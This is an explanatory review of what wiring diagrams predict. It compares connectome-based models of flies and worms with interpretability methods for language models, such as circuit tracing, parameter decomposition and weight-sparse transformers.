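The correct group had the lowest error, but by less than 0.4%. A circuit with T4c reversed can do nearly as well because the decoder trains alongside it and can learn to decode T4c activity as downward motion. Measuring T4c's preferred direction resolves the ambiguity. Keeping only the models in which T4c prefers upward motion also gives the correct light and dark preferences for two of its input cells, Mi4 and Mi9, so once the wiring is known, recording from one cell type can improve predictions for others.

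Lappalainen and colleagues thought that the method works partly because each neuron connects to only a small share of the others. They tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network stood in for an animal, and they trained a second network on the same task, giving it the first network's connections but not their strengths. The median correlation between corresponding units was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Fewer connections leave fewer unknown strengths, and so fewer ways to do the task. When the second network also had a noisy estimate of each strength, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the connections were. The fly model falls between knowing no strengths and having an estimate of each, because synapse counts indicate relative strengths only among connections between the same two cell types. These correlations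 may not carry over to the fly, because the digit networks had no loops and the optic lobe has many.

A more basic limitation is that the method requires knowing what the circuit is for. Motion detection in the fly is well studied, and most of the neurons that Lappalainen and colleagues checked were already well understood. John Tuthill, who models the fly's walking circuits, told The Transmitter that this was true of most published models.

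### Recordings from 43 cell types

In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) recorded the visual responses of 43 cell types in the fly and compared them with predictions from connectomes. A conference abstract on the work, *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025), reports that the connectome accurately predicts which orientations, directions of motion and colours a cell prefers. But the area that a neuron's branches cover did not predict the size of its receptive field, the part of the visual scene that it responds to. Many models assume it does, according to The Transmitter.

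The recordings also count against both simulations' assumption that a neuron adds up its inputs in proportion to their synapse counts. (The motion model assumes this only for inputs from the same cell type.) Currier found that such a sum describes the responses poorly, because strong inputs have more influence than their share of synapses suggests. If one input has 50 synapses and another has 10, a count-based model gives the first five times as much weight, which the recordings suggest is often too little. Strong inputs to the same cell also tend to respond alike, so they reinforce each other.

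Cell types with similar connections did not tend to have similar responses, although types with similar responses did tend to have similar connections. This can happen if similar wiring is much more common than similar responses. Suppose that 40 of 100 pairs of cell types have similar wiring, and that only five pairs, all among those 40, have similar responses. Every pair with similar responses would then have similar wiring, but only one in eight of the pairs with similar wiring would have similar responses.

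This suggests that finding a familiar neuron with similar connections is an unreliable way to work out what an unknown neuron does. It is weaker evidence against simulations, which follow signals through the whole network and so can predict different effects from neurons with similar direct connections, as happened with JO-CE and JO-F. A simple rule based on a neuron's shape also failed to predict receptive field size, but the motion model, which calculates receptive fields from the connections, gave the correct widths for the main cells that supply T4 and T5. A fairer test of the simulations would compare their predictions for all 43 types with the recordings.

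Thomas Clandinin compares connectome-based models to a pointillist painting, which shows a clear picture from a distance but not up close. "Some of the papers have tried to stare at every dot," he told The Transmitter. Modellers reply that a model doesn't need to be right about every neuron to be useful. Jakob Macke, who worked on the motion model, wants to use such models to plan experiments. His model suggests that several other cell types, including TmY3, may also detect motion, which he calls "an empirical question". *Linking structure and function* (2025), a comment in Nature Methods, goes further and says that fly connectomes already show that function can be predicted from structure. Judging by the recordings, that is true of some functions but not others.

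Cells of the same type also differ more than the models allow. *Imprecision in Vision* (Wernet and Silies, 2026) reviews evidence that they vary in which partners they have and in their relative numbers of synapses. The motion model uses one average circuit for the whole eye, so it cannot show what effect these differences have. Some may be noise, but others may suit different parts of the eye to different tasks.

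### Functions read directly from the map

Some predictions can be made from the wiring diagram without a simulation. Sebastian Seung, who defended connectomes in the 2012 debate, made one about Dm3 neurons in the optic lobe. Anatomists had previously described two subtypes, whose branches seemed to lie at random. Sorting the cells by their connections revealed a third subtype and made it clear that each subtype runs along a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), Seung predicted that the three Dm3 types and three related TmY types help the fly see shapes by responding to the orientation of lines and edges.

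Suppose a cell receives excitation from five points in a row. A bar lying along the row covers all five, while a bar across it covers only one, so the cell should respond more to the first. According to *Connectomes*, later recordings from living flies confirmed this prediction. Currier and Clandinin also found that the wiring predicts orientation well, along with other properties.

Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, applied the same kind of reasoning to the pathway from the eye to the fly's internal compass. They traced at least ten parallel channels, each carrying signals from a different part of the visual field. The upper part is over-represented, which suggests that the compass relies on cues in the sky. They also predicted the receptive fields of two types of neuron in the pathway, and imaging results matched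 the predictions.

Other predictions concern the effect of a single group of neurons. *Connectomes* describes a study of eight neurons in the male nerve cord that connect to the output fibres of the giant fibre neurons, which trigger escape. The wiring suggested that these eight neurons influence escape, and activating them did make the giant fibres easier to excite. A circuit model built from the wiring also predicted that some neurons need feedback connections to respond to particular hues, and disrupting the feedback in flies confirmed this.

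The same review describes a simulation of the circuits for walking, built from the connections in the male nerve cord. In the simulation, the researchers activated DNg100, a neuron that runs from the brain to the cord and can make a fly walk. By testing the neurons downstream of it, they found a group of three that could generate a rhythm for moving the legs. They also predicted that DNb08, another neuron from the brain that nobody had tested, drives a rhythm of its own. When they activated DNb08 in living flies, the legs moved rhythmically, but not as they do in walking.

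Producing a rhythm in simulated neurons is not enough to simulate walking, because legs have weight, touch the ground and send signals back to the nerve cord. Researchers have therefore begun to connect these models to simulated bodies. The latest version of NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation of a fly, includes a visual network based on the connectome. Srinivas Turaga, another of the motion model's creators, worked on a simulated fly that walks and flies, but The Transmitter reports that it is controlled by an artificial neural network that was not taken from the connectome.

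Researchers are more likely to publish predictions that work, so it is hard to say how often predictions read directly from the wiring diagram succeed. The 164 comparisons by Shiu and colleagues and the 43 cell types recorded by Currier and Clandinin are better evidence because they include the failures. They suggest that the fly's wiring diagram, once its connections are labelled excitatory or inhibitory, is good for predicting which neurons belong to a pathway and what kind of feature a cell type responds to, but much less reliable for details such as firing rates, receptive field size, or how a neuron combines its inputs.

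## If a simulated animal behaves correctly, was the wiring the reason?

Several teams have attached a simulated nervous system to a simulated body, and some of the resulting animals walk. But these models usually also contain parts that researchers trained to produce walking, and those parts, rather than the wiring diagram, may be the reason the animals walk.

In early 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual fly. According to the company, simulated sights and smells drove the sensory neurons of a brain model built from a connectome, and software turned the activity of selected output neurons into a few simple commands for the body. The leg movements came from a slightly modified version of an existing controller that had learned to imitate walking flies. The fly could therefore walk realistically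 regardless of what the brain model did, and the wiring could at most affect which movements it made and when.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that some neuroscientists accused Eon of gross misrepresentation. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly feeding model and is now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed. He told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*).

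### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) responded with a deliberately wrong model that connected the worm's nervous system to a fly's body.

1. Simulated sensors on the fly's body produce 148 signals about the angles of its legs and body and how these are changing.
2. Each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons receives a random mixture of these signals, whether the cell normally detects touch, chemicals or something else.
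3. Activity spreads through the worm's nervous system. Synapse counts set the connection strengths, and each neuron's transmitter sets their sign. Training changes neither.
4. An artificial network, the decoder, compresses the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and converts these into forces for the 42 actuators that move the fly's legs.
5. The legs move, the sensors produce new signals, and the cycle repeats.

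Brunton and colleagues trained only the decoder. They used deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network over many trials to increase a score. The score was higher when the model's leg movements more closely matched those of real walking flies. After training, the model walked with realistic joint movements and leg coordination. However, worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

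A short calculation shows how a decoder can do this. Suppose that two worm neurons rise and fall rhythmically, one as cos θ and the other as sin θ, where θ advances steadily through each cycle. If a leg needs a force of size A, shifted in time by φ, the decoder can use the identity

A cos(θ + φ) = (A cos φ) cos θ − (A sin φ) sin θ

The calculation needs only two weights for each actuator, A cos φ and −A sin φ. A walking fly moves its legs in two groups of three, half a cycle apart, so one group's weights can be the negatives of the other's. The calculation works for any two neurons with these rhythms, in a worm, a fly or a random network. In a related method called reservoir computing, engineers leave a network with rich activity untrained and train only the part that reads its output.

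The sphinx also shows why realistic walking is weak evidence for a model's wiring. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model walk changes the odds that its wiring is right by

odds after = odds before × P(walks | right wiring) / P(walks | wrong wiring)

If a trained decoder can make almost any network walk, both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

However, one wrong network that walks does not show that almost any network would. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could replace the worm's, but they did not test this, and a reviewer asked them to run shuffled and random versions. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and two reviewers in the reports published with *The digital sphinx* thought the worm's wiring might contain a real rhythm generator that the decoder adapted for walking. One of them suspected that the trick would work less well for visual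 navigation or other behaviours that are not simple rhythms. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in the worm's neurons to signals from the moving legs. Cutting off those signals would show whether the worm's wiring can keep a rhythm going by itself.

No one could have told from the walking alone that the model was meaningless, and the same reviewer asked how anyone could have known if its builders had not made it that way deliberately.

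### Video games

The release of the male fly connectome led to a burst of amateur demonstrations in September 2026. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* (2026) describes one by Alex Wormuth, in which images from Doom stimulate the connectome's sensory neurons and the resulting activity operates the game's controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, in the hope that the simulated fly will learn. Jessica Paquette connected the same map to Super Mario 64, and her video shows Mario repeatedly bumping into walls. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* mentions versions for Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

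Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at how these demonstrations worked. Most of those whose code he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one song and did not work on others, so it made little use of its visual input. Other developers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or trained the connectome's own connection strengths. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in such cases.

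*FlyJack* uses a simulation of the female fly brain to play blackjack. It encodes the player's total, the dealer's card and whether the player has a usable ace in the firing rates of different smell neurons. The synapses never change, and the leg gestures are scripted animations. The only trained part is a linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the brain's activity to decide whether to draw another card. The simulated brain may help by combining the three inputs in ways that a weighted sum cannot, but a random network might combine them just as well. Training the same readout on a random network, and on the three inputs alone, would show how much the fly's wiring adds.

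Failures are also hard to interpret. In *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn*, Downes (2026) suggests that fly brains may be incapable of learning Pong, after a simulation did not improve at the game. But the builder had to choose which neurons would receive the image, which would move the paddle, and how the synapses would change with experience. A mistake in any of these choices could have prevented learning even if the wiring was suitable.

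### Scrambling the wiring

To find out whether the wiring matters, researchers can replace it with a scrambled version and repeat the experiment. The simplest replacement is a random graph with the same number of neurons and connections. However, real neurons differ widely in how many partners they have, and a random graph removes most of those differences, so the real wiring could perform better for that reason alone. A better control is degree-preserving rewiring, which repeatedly picks two connections, such as A→B and C→D, and swaps their targets to give A→D and C→B. Every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections, but its partners change.

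Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used both controls on a simulated walking fly in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They trained each network to imitate an artificial controller that could already make the fly walk, then trained the network further by reinforcement learning. This table gives the average error in the fly's orientation, in degrees.

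| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Sharpest turn tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly connectome | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Fly connectome without signs or synapse counts | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random graph | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

The rewired graphs also lacked signs and synapse counts, so the fair comparison is with the second row. The real wiring still did better, but its advantage on the sharpest turn was about half as large as in a comparison with the first row.

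Jin and colleagues' result is evidence that the fly's wiring helps a network learn to walk, but not that the model walks the way a fly does. They used a map of the brain without the nerve cord, so a trained decoder had to replace it. They also treated glutamate as excitatory, an assumption that had made the feeding model's predictions worse. The simulated fly still walked well. The rewired network also walked, and someone watching a video of it might well have wrongly attributed its walking to the fly's connectome.

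### Equal starting points

A comparison can also be unfair if the networks start with parameters already trained on the real network's wiring. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows this with the fly motion-detection model of Lappalainen and colleagues. At first, both the connectome and a random graph started with parameters trained on the connectome, and after five more training steps the connectome was ahead. Dhiman then gave both networks the same untrained starting parameters, and finally replaced the random graph with a rewired one. The differences below are the control's value minus the connectome's, so a positive difference means the connectome did better, if less error and less activity are better.

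| Starting parameters | Control | Difference in error | Difference in activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the connectome | Random graph | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| Untrained | Random graph | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Untrained | Degree-preserving rewiring | 0.0003 | −0.011 |

Dhiman concludes that the apparent advantage came from the unequal start and the weak control. The first row does show how an unequal start can mislead, but the last two are weak evidence about whether the fly's wiring helps with learning. The networks in those rows had barely begun to learn, so they would be expected to perform alike. Their task was to report the direction of a moving edge as the pair (cos θ, sin θ). A network that always answered (0, 0) would have an average squared error of (cos² θ + sin² θ)/2, or 0.5, for every direction. After five steps from an untrained start, the connectome's error was 0.516 and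 the rewired graphs' was 0.517, both slightly worse than 0.5.

The rewiring was also limited. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections, and each swap moves two, so at least two thirds of the connections stayed where they were.

*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026), a later study with more training and more thorough rewiring, found a large difference between the real and rewired graphs. It used the whole male fly connectome, kept the inputs and outputs fixed, and trained the strength of every connection from random starting values. On additions not seen in training, the real graph was right 93% of the time and the rewired graphs 68%. When matching simulated touches and other leg sensations to English descriptions, the real graph scored 62% and the rewired graphs 44%, where guessing would give about 17%.

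Cho and colleagues also compared the real graph with 20 different rewirings on the language task, using one arrangement of inputs and outputs. The real graph scored 71%, and the best rewiring scored 59%. If the real graph were no different in kind from the rewired ones, it would come first by chance one time in 21.

The fly's graph therefore has some useful property beyond the number of connections each neuron has. That property may be reciprocity, since 30% of connections in the real graph have a partner running the opposite way, compared with about 0.5% after rewiring. If reciprocity explains the result, many other graphs with two-way connections might do equally well. The result is also of limited use for predicting fly behaviour, because training replaced the strength and sign of every connection, and the task, sums in English, is not one that flies perform.

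### What exact wiring does when nothing is trained

Training makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the wiring. In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), Therianos, an independent researcher, avoided this problem by simulating 2,825 neurons of the fly larva without any training. He made every neuron respond to input in the same way and used synapse counts as the connection strengths. He then compared the result with 1,000 rewired versions that preserved each neuron's number of connections and total outgoing strength.

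Some properties barely changed after rewiring. One measure of how strongly the network amplifies activity was 1.325 for the real wiring and averaged 1.309 for the rewired versions, compared with 2.079 for a random network. This match is partly built into the comparison, because total outgoing strength helps set the amplification. But the number of independent directions activity could take was also nearly the same in the real and rewired networks when Therianos drove the whole network. Someone who knew only how many connections each neuron had, and how strong they were, could have predicted these properties quite well.

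To see where activity went, Therianos sent random signals into the network through 80 input neurons and counted how many neurons responded above a threshold.

| Network | What it shares with the real wiring | Neurons active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larval connectome | Everything | 20% |
| Rewired within cell classes | Connections and outgoing strength per neuron, connections between each pair of classes | 39% |
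| Rewired freely | Connections and outgoing strength per neuron | 67% |
| Random | Number of neurons and connections | 100% |

The pattern of which cell classes connect to each other thus explains part of the confinement, and the exact partners within those classes explain more. Rewiring within classes had the largest effect in the mushroom body, the insect's learning centre, where it raised the share of active Kenyon cells, the main cells there, from 6.5% to 95%.

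The free rewiring did not preserve the total strength of each neuron's incoming connections, which could have exaggerated the effect. When Therianos restored these totals in a rewired network, they accounted for about 37% of the difference. However, the neurons active in that network only partly overlapped with those active in the real one.

Repeated runs also exposed a false positive. The Kenyon cells had seemed to spread their inputs over unusually many dimensions, and in the best run the real wiring produced more dimensions than any of the 30 rewired versions. Its average over three runs was well within the range of the rewired versions, so Therianos withdrew the claim.

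This is a much stronger test of the wiring than Dhiman's, but it was done only in a model. The main simulations ignored whether connections excite or inhibit, although the confinement persisted in further runs that included this distinction. Therianos did not compare the results with recordings or behaviour. The input neurons exclude the larva's smell receptors, so the 20% figure does not predict how much of the brain responds to an odour.

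### A test that wiring could fail

Researchers could test the wiring more fairly by connecting each sensory and motor neuron to the sensor or muscle it serves in the animal, instead of training a network to find a mapping that works. Brunton and colleagues note that biologists have worked out only part of this mapping for the fly's thousands of sensory and motor neurons. Any remaining trained parts can distort the results of later experiments. For instance, if someone silences a neuron in the model and the fly stumbles, it may be because the decoder was not trained on such activity.

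The model should also predict what happens when experimenters activate or silence particular neurons in living animals, as the feeding model did with only one adjusted number. Training a decoder to imitate normal walking gives it no information about which neurons a real fly needs to walk, so correct predictions would be hard to explain without the wiring. The evidence would be stronger if scrambled networks, with the same training and equivalent starting points, failed to make those predictions. If the model with the real wiring correctly predicted 16 of 20 such experiments and the scrambled versions averaged 15, the specific wiring would explain little of the model's success.

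Creamer, Leifer and Pillow's worm model has already passed a similar test, including the comparison with shuffled connections, but it predicts only neural activity and does not simulate a body.

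## When every weight of an artificial network is known, what is still hard to predict?

Researchers who model worms and flies have to guess or fit whatever the wiring diagram leaves out. Engineers who build a language model have its complete specification, so they can run it to see how it responds to a particular prompt.

However, a run covers only one prompt, and people want to know about prompts that nobody has tried. Suppose a company tests a model on 10,000 prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000. The company can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million similar prompts a day would produce 300 failures a day.

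### Chance and the environment

Even for a single prompt, the weights usually fix only the probabilities of different answers. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. A program typically draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the chance of drawing the most likely token every time is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Without the seed for these random draws, a forecaster can give only probabilities.

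Predictions become harder still when a model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser and responding to what they return. If a_t is the model's action at step t and o_t is what comes back, then

a_t = f(o_0, a_1, o_1, …, a_(t−1), o_(t−1))

o_t = g(a_1, …, a_t, state of the world)

where o_0 is the initial instruction. The weights fix f, apart from the random draws, but g depends on websites, files and people. If an agent has to book the cheapest flight, its weights determine which flight it would choose from any list of prices, but they contain no information about tomorrow's prices. With just two possible replies at each step, 20 steps allow about a million different histories.

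The agent's own actions also change what it encounters later. If it deletes a file, the file is missing at every later step, and if it annoys a customer, the customer's next message will be different. So two copies of the same model with the same instructions can end up doing very different things if one comes across a password and the other doesn't. Testing in simulation helps only to the extent that the simulated tools and people respond like real ones.

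The environment can also make some predictions easy. A model without email or network access will not send an email, whatever its weights. Engineers can rule out many actions this way without understanding the model, as long as the restriction holds.

For everything else, the alternative to more testing is to work out the model's behaviour from its weights. This is possible for the 64-bit adder, whose wiring shows that it adds every pair of numbers correctly, but the weights of a trained network are much harder to interpret.

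### More features than units

Unlike the variables in a well-written program, most units in a language model don't have a single meaning. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Networks seem to represent many more features than they have units, by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several units. This is called superposition.

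Two units can represent three features, A, B and C. Suppose A sets the units to (1, 0), B sets them to (−0.5, 0.87) and C sets them to (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows on a graph, these patterns have equal length and are 120 degrees apart. If several features are present, their patterns add up. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each unit's activity by the corresponding number in that feature's pattern and adds the results.

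| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer treats negative readings as zero, it recovers A perfectly when A is alone. When two features are present, each comes out at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

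Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, that the weights get mixed up too. Suppose a later unit should respond only to A, so it has a weight of 1 from the first unit and 0 from the second. Because B and C also affect the first unit, the later unit has an effective weight of −0.5 from each of them. An effective weight between two features is called a virtual weight. If it is only a side effect of superposition and doesn't help the network, it is called an interference weight.

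One weight can also do two useful jobs. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a network has to double two features but has only one unit to carry them. It represents one feature as positive activity and the other as negative, and a single weight of 2 doubles both. Changing this weight to alter the first feature would also alter the second.

### Connections that depend on the input

Current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of units much like those described earlier. Attention layers move information between tokens, and their effective connections change with every prompt.

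An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head uses its weights to compute three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. Leaving out a scaling factor, the strength of the connection from token j to token i is

A_ij = e^(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m e^(q_i · k_m)

where q_i · k_j is a score for how well token i's query matches token j's key, and the sum runs over all the tokens that token i can draw on. The head then adds up those tokens' values in proportion to these strengths.

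In attention, the weights fix the rule for calculating the strength of connections between tokens, but the strengths themselves depend on the whole text so far. If there are two tokens to attend to, with scores of 2 and 0, the connection strengths are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third token with a score of 2 lowers the first strength to 0.47, even though that connection's query and key haven't changed. A connectome has no equivalent of this, because although neuromodulators also change connection strengths, attention recalculates them for every token.

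In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) proposed studying the weights that determine where an attention head attends separately from those that determine what it passes on. For transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP, they wrote that tables of which tokens make which next tokens more likely can be read directly from the weights. As the example with three tokens shows, these tables don't give the output for a particular text, because how much each entry counts depends on which other tokens the head can attend to.

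### Tracing one prompt at a time

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoided much of this difficulty by studying one prompt at a time. They first trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers of the model they were studying. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at any one token. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, which is rarer among the model's own units.

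They then ran the model on a prompt and froze every attention strength at its value in that run. With attention frozen, the effect of one feature on another is

effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (virtual weight from s to t)

and the total input to a feature is the sum of the effects on it. The result is a graph that runs from the prompt through the active features to the output. After removing the least influential features, the researchers had a graph small enough to study, though often still with hundreds of features.

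For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed three main routes. Two estimated the size of the answer, one more precisely than the other, and the third computed the last digit, using a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as the graph suggested. The new digit, 8, is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph was a good guide to which digit would change, but was less reliable for its new value.

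Across many prompts, a feature's influence on other features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching that feature off. Predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers but much worse many layers later. The graph for a prompt reproduces the model's output exactly because the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in as a correction, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Without the correction, the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model led to the same most likely next token as the original model in only half of the test cases.

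Freezing attention also leaves some of the most interesting steps out of the graph. When "Aunt" appears again in a text that has mentioned Aunt Sally, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label of option B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

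A July 2025 follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish this work, added explanations of attention in terms of pairs of features. But freezing attention is still common, as in *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). Another 2026 paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, removes the need for a replacement network. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's own MLP units gave descriptions as sparse as those from a common type of learned feature, and they traced circuits through these units directly.

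Each graph holds for only one prompt, which is its main limitation for prediction. A new prompt activates other features and produces different attention strengths, so researchers have to run the model on it to draw a new graph, and by then they already know the output. A graph can suggest how the model would respond to similar prompts, but researchers have to test those suggestions.

### Reading the connections for all prompts

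Unlike the graphs, the virtual weights between features along direct routes, which bypass attention, do not depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also tried to read these weights, which they called global weights, as a general description of the model, but interference made this difficult. Many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for naming games connected it to apparently unrelated features. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active at the same time, in which case the weight has no effect on the model's behaviour.

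The researchers had more success when they looked only at features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. Most of the connections among these features made sense. For example, the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both excited features for saying a number that ends in 5. But selecting the features required running the model on the sums. A more general remedy, which gives more weight to connections between features that are often active together, also requires recorded activity.

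In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wrote out all the virtual weights, about 331 million, between the tokens, positions, features and outputs of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The virtual weights outnumber the parameters because each is a product of several parameters, and each parameter contributes to many of them.

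In one example, the model had to continue the word ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" favoured the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight could only make predictions worse. Other parts of the model mostly cancelled its effect. Someone reading the weights by size would have taken it for an important connection.

To find the weights that matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each one affected the model's output over 537 million tokens of text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Choosing which weights to remove by size worked far worse. But when they measured a sample of the weights directly, nearly half improved predictions slightly on average. That leaves tens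 of millions of weights to interpret, for a model with under three million parameters. They suspect that choosing better features would help more than filtering the weights better.

### Splitting the weights into parts

A transcoder may compute the right output in a different way from the model it imitates. Parameter decomposition avoids this risk by splitting up the model's own weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They treated all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and looked for simpler lists that add up to it, each containing one mechanism.

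Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

where part c responds to the activity pattern v_c and produces the pattern u_c. A second network learns to estimate which parts are necessary at each token. The training favours parts that are needed rarely, and requires that the model's output stay nearly the same when the unnecessary parts are removed.

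The output has to stay the same when any combination of the unnecessary parts is removed, not only when all of them are. Suppose one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary, although removing either one alone changes the output by 3. A version from 2025 checked random combinations. The 2026 version also searches for the combination that changes the output most.

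The method found about 10,000 parts in use in the model, of which about 205 were necessary at a typical token. Many had a clear role, and they often spanned several attention heads. For example, one pair of parts made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention. This is progress on explaining attention patterns, which circuit tracing usually holds fixed.

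The parts still describe the model imperfectly. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the parts judged to have any importance, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original had reached after 12% of its training. A longer search also found many damaging combinations. The model's predictions had moved by 0.83 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, after 20 steps of searching, and by 40 after 320 steps.

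The search matters because small circuits can be misleading. The researchers looked for the parts that predict a closing angle bracket in a short piece of text. Without the damaging search, they found a neat circuit of 14 parts, but it failed completely once they switched other, supposedly unnecessary parts back on in damaging combinations. With the search, a circuit for the same prediction two tokens earlier had 162 parts. (Finding the smallest circuit that works can also be a hard computational problem in itself.)

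They also used the parts to edit the model by hand. One part was active almost only at the start of emoticons, such as on the colon in a smiley. By changing the pattern this part produces, they got the model to continue with "o", making a surprised face. Compared with this manual edit, fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, while fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects in nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers picked emoticons because they looked easy, so the result shows only that some edits have predictable effects. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) similarly splits a trained model's weight matrices into factors that are mostly zeros.

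### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with few connections cannot easily take part in many different computations, so there is less room for superposition.

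For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task when everything outside it was frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ("dense") models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark needed only nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head uses the first unit's output to find the mark and copies the second unit's output to the end of the string.

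For a given size, sparser models are less capable, and a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. They also linked a sparse model to an existing dense one. In two test cases, changing a feature in the sparse model produced a corresponding change in the dense one, though more clearly in one case than the other.

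A small circuit is not necessarily the one the model uses, as Drori (2026) showed in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then applied the same kind of search to a task no sensible model would do, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, so it can partly create the behaviour it is supposed to explain. This circuit had about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

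Single weights are also easier to interpret in sparse models than in dense ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rules passed for 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Most weights therefore failed even in the sparse models, and the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

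### What came from the weights alone

None of these methods worked from the weights alone.

| Method | Taken from the weights | Needed the model's activity on text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit tracing | How information passes between layers | Learning the features and their meanings, attention strengths, which features are active |
| Global weights | Virtual weights between the features | Learning the features, separating useful weights from interference |
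| Parameter decomposition | The parts must add up to the weights | Finding the parts and when each is necessary |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Which connections exist | Finding the circuit for a task, working out what its units represent |

Like the best model of the worm, they combine wiring with recordings. The worm model needed recordings because the connection strengths were unknown. In an artificial network the strengths are known exactly, but recordings are still needed to find out what the units and connections represent.

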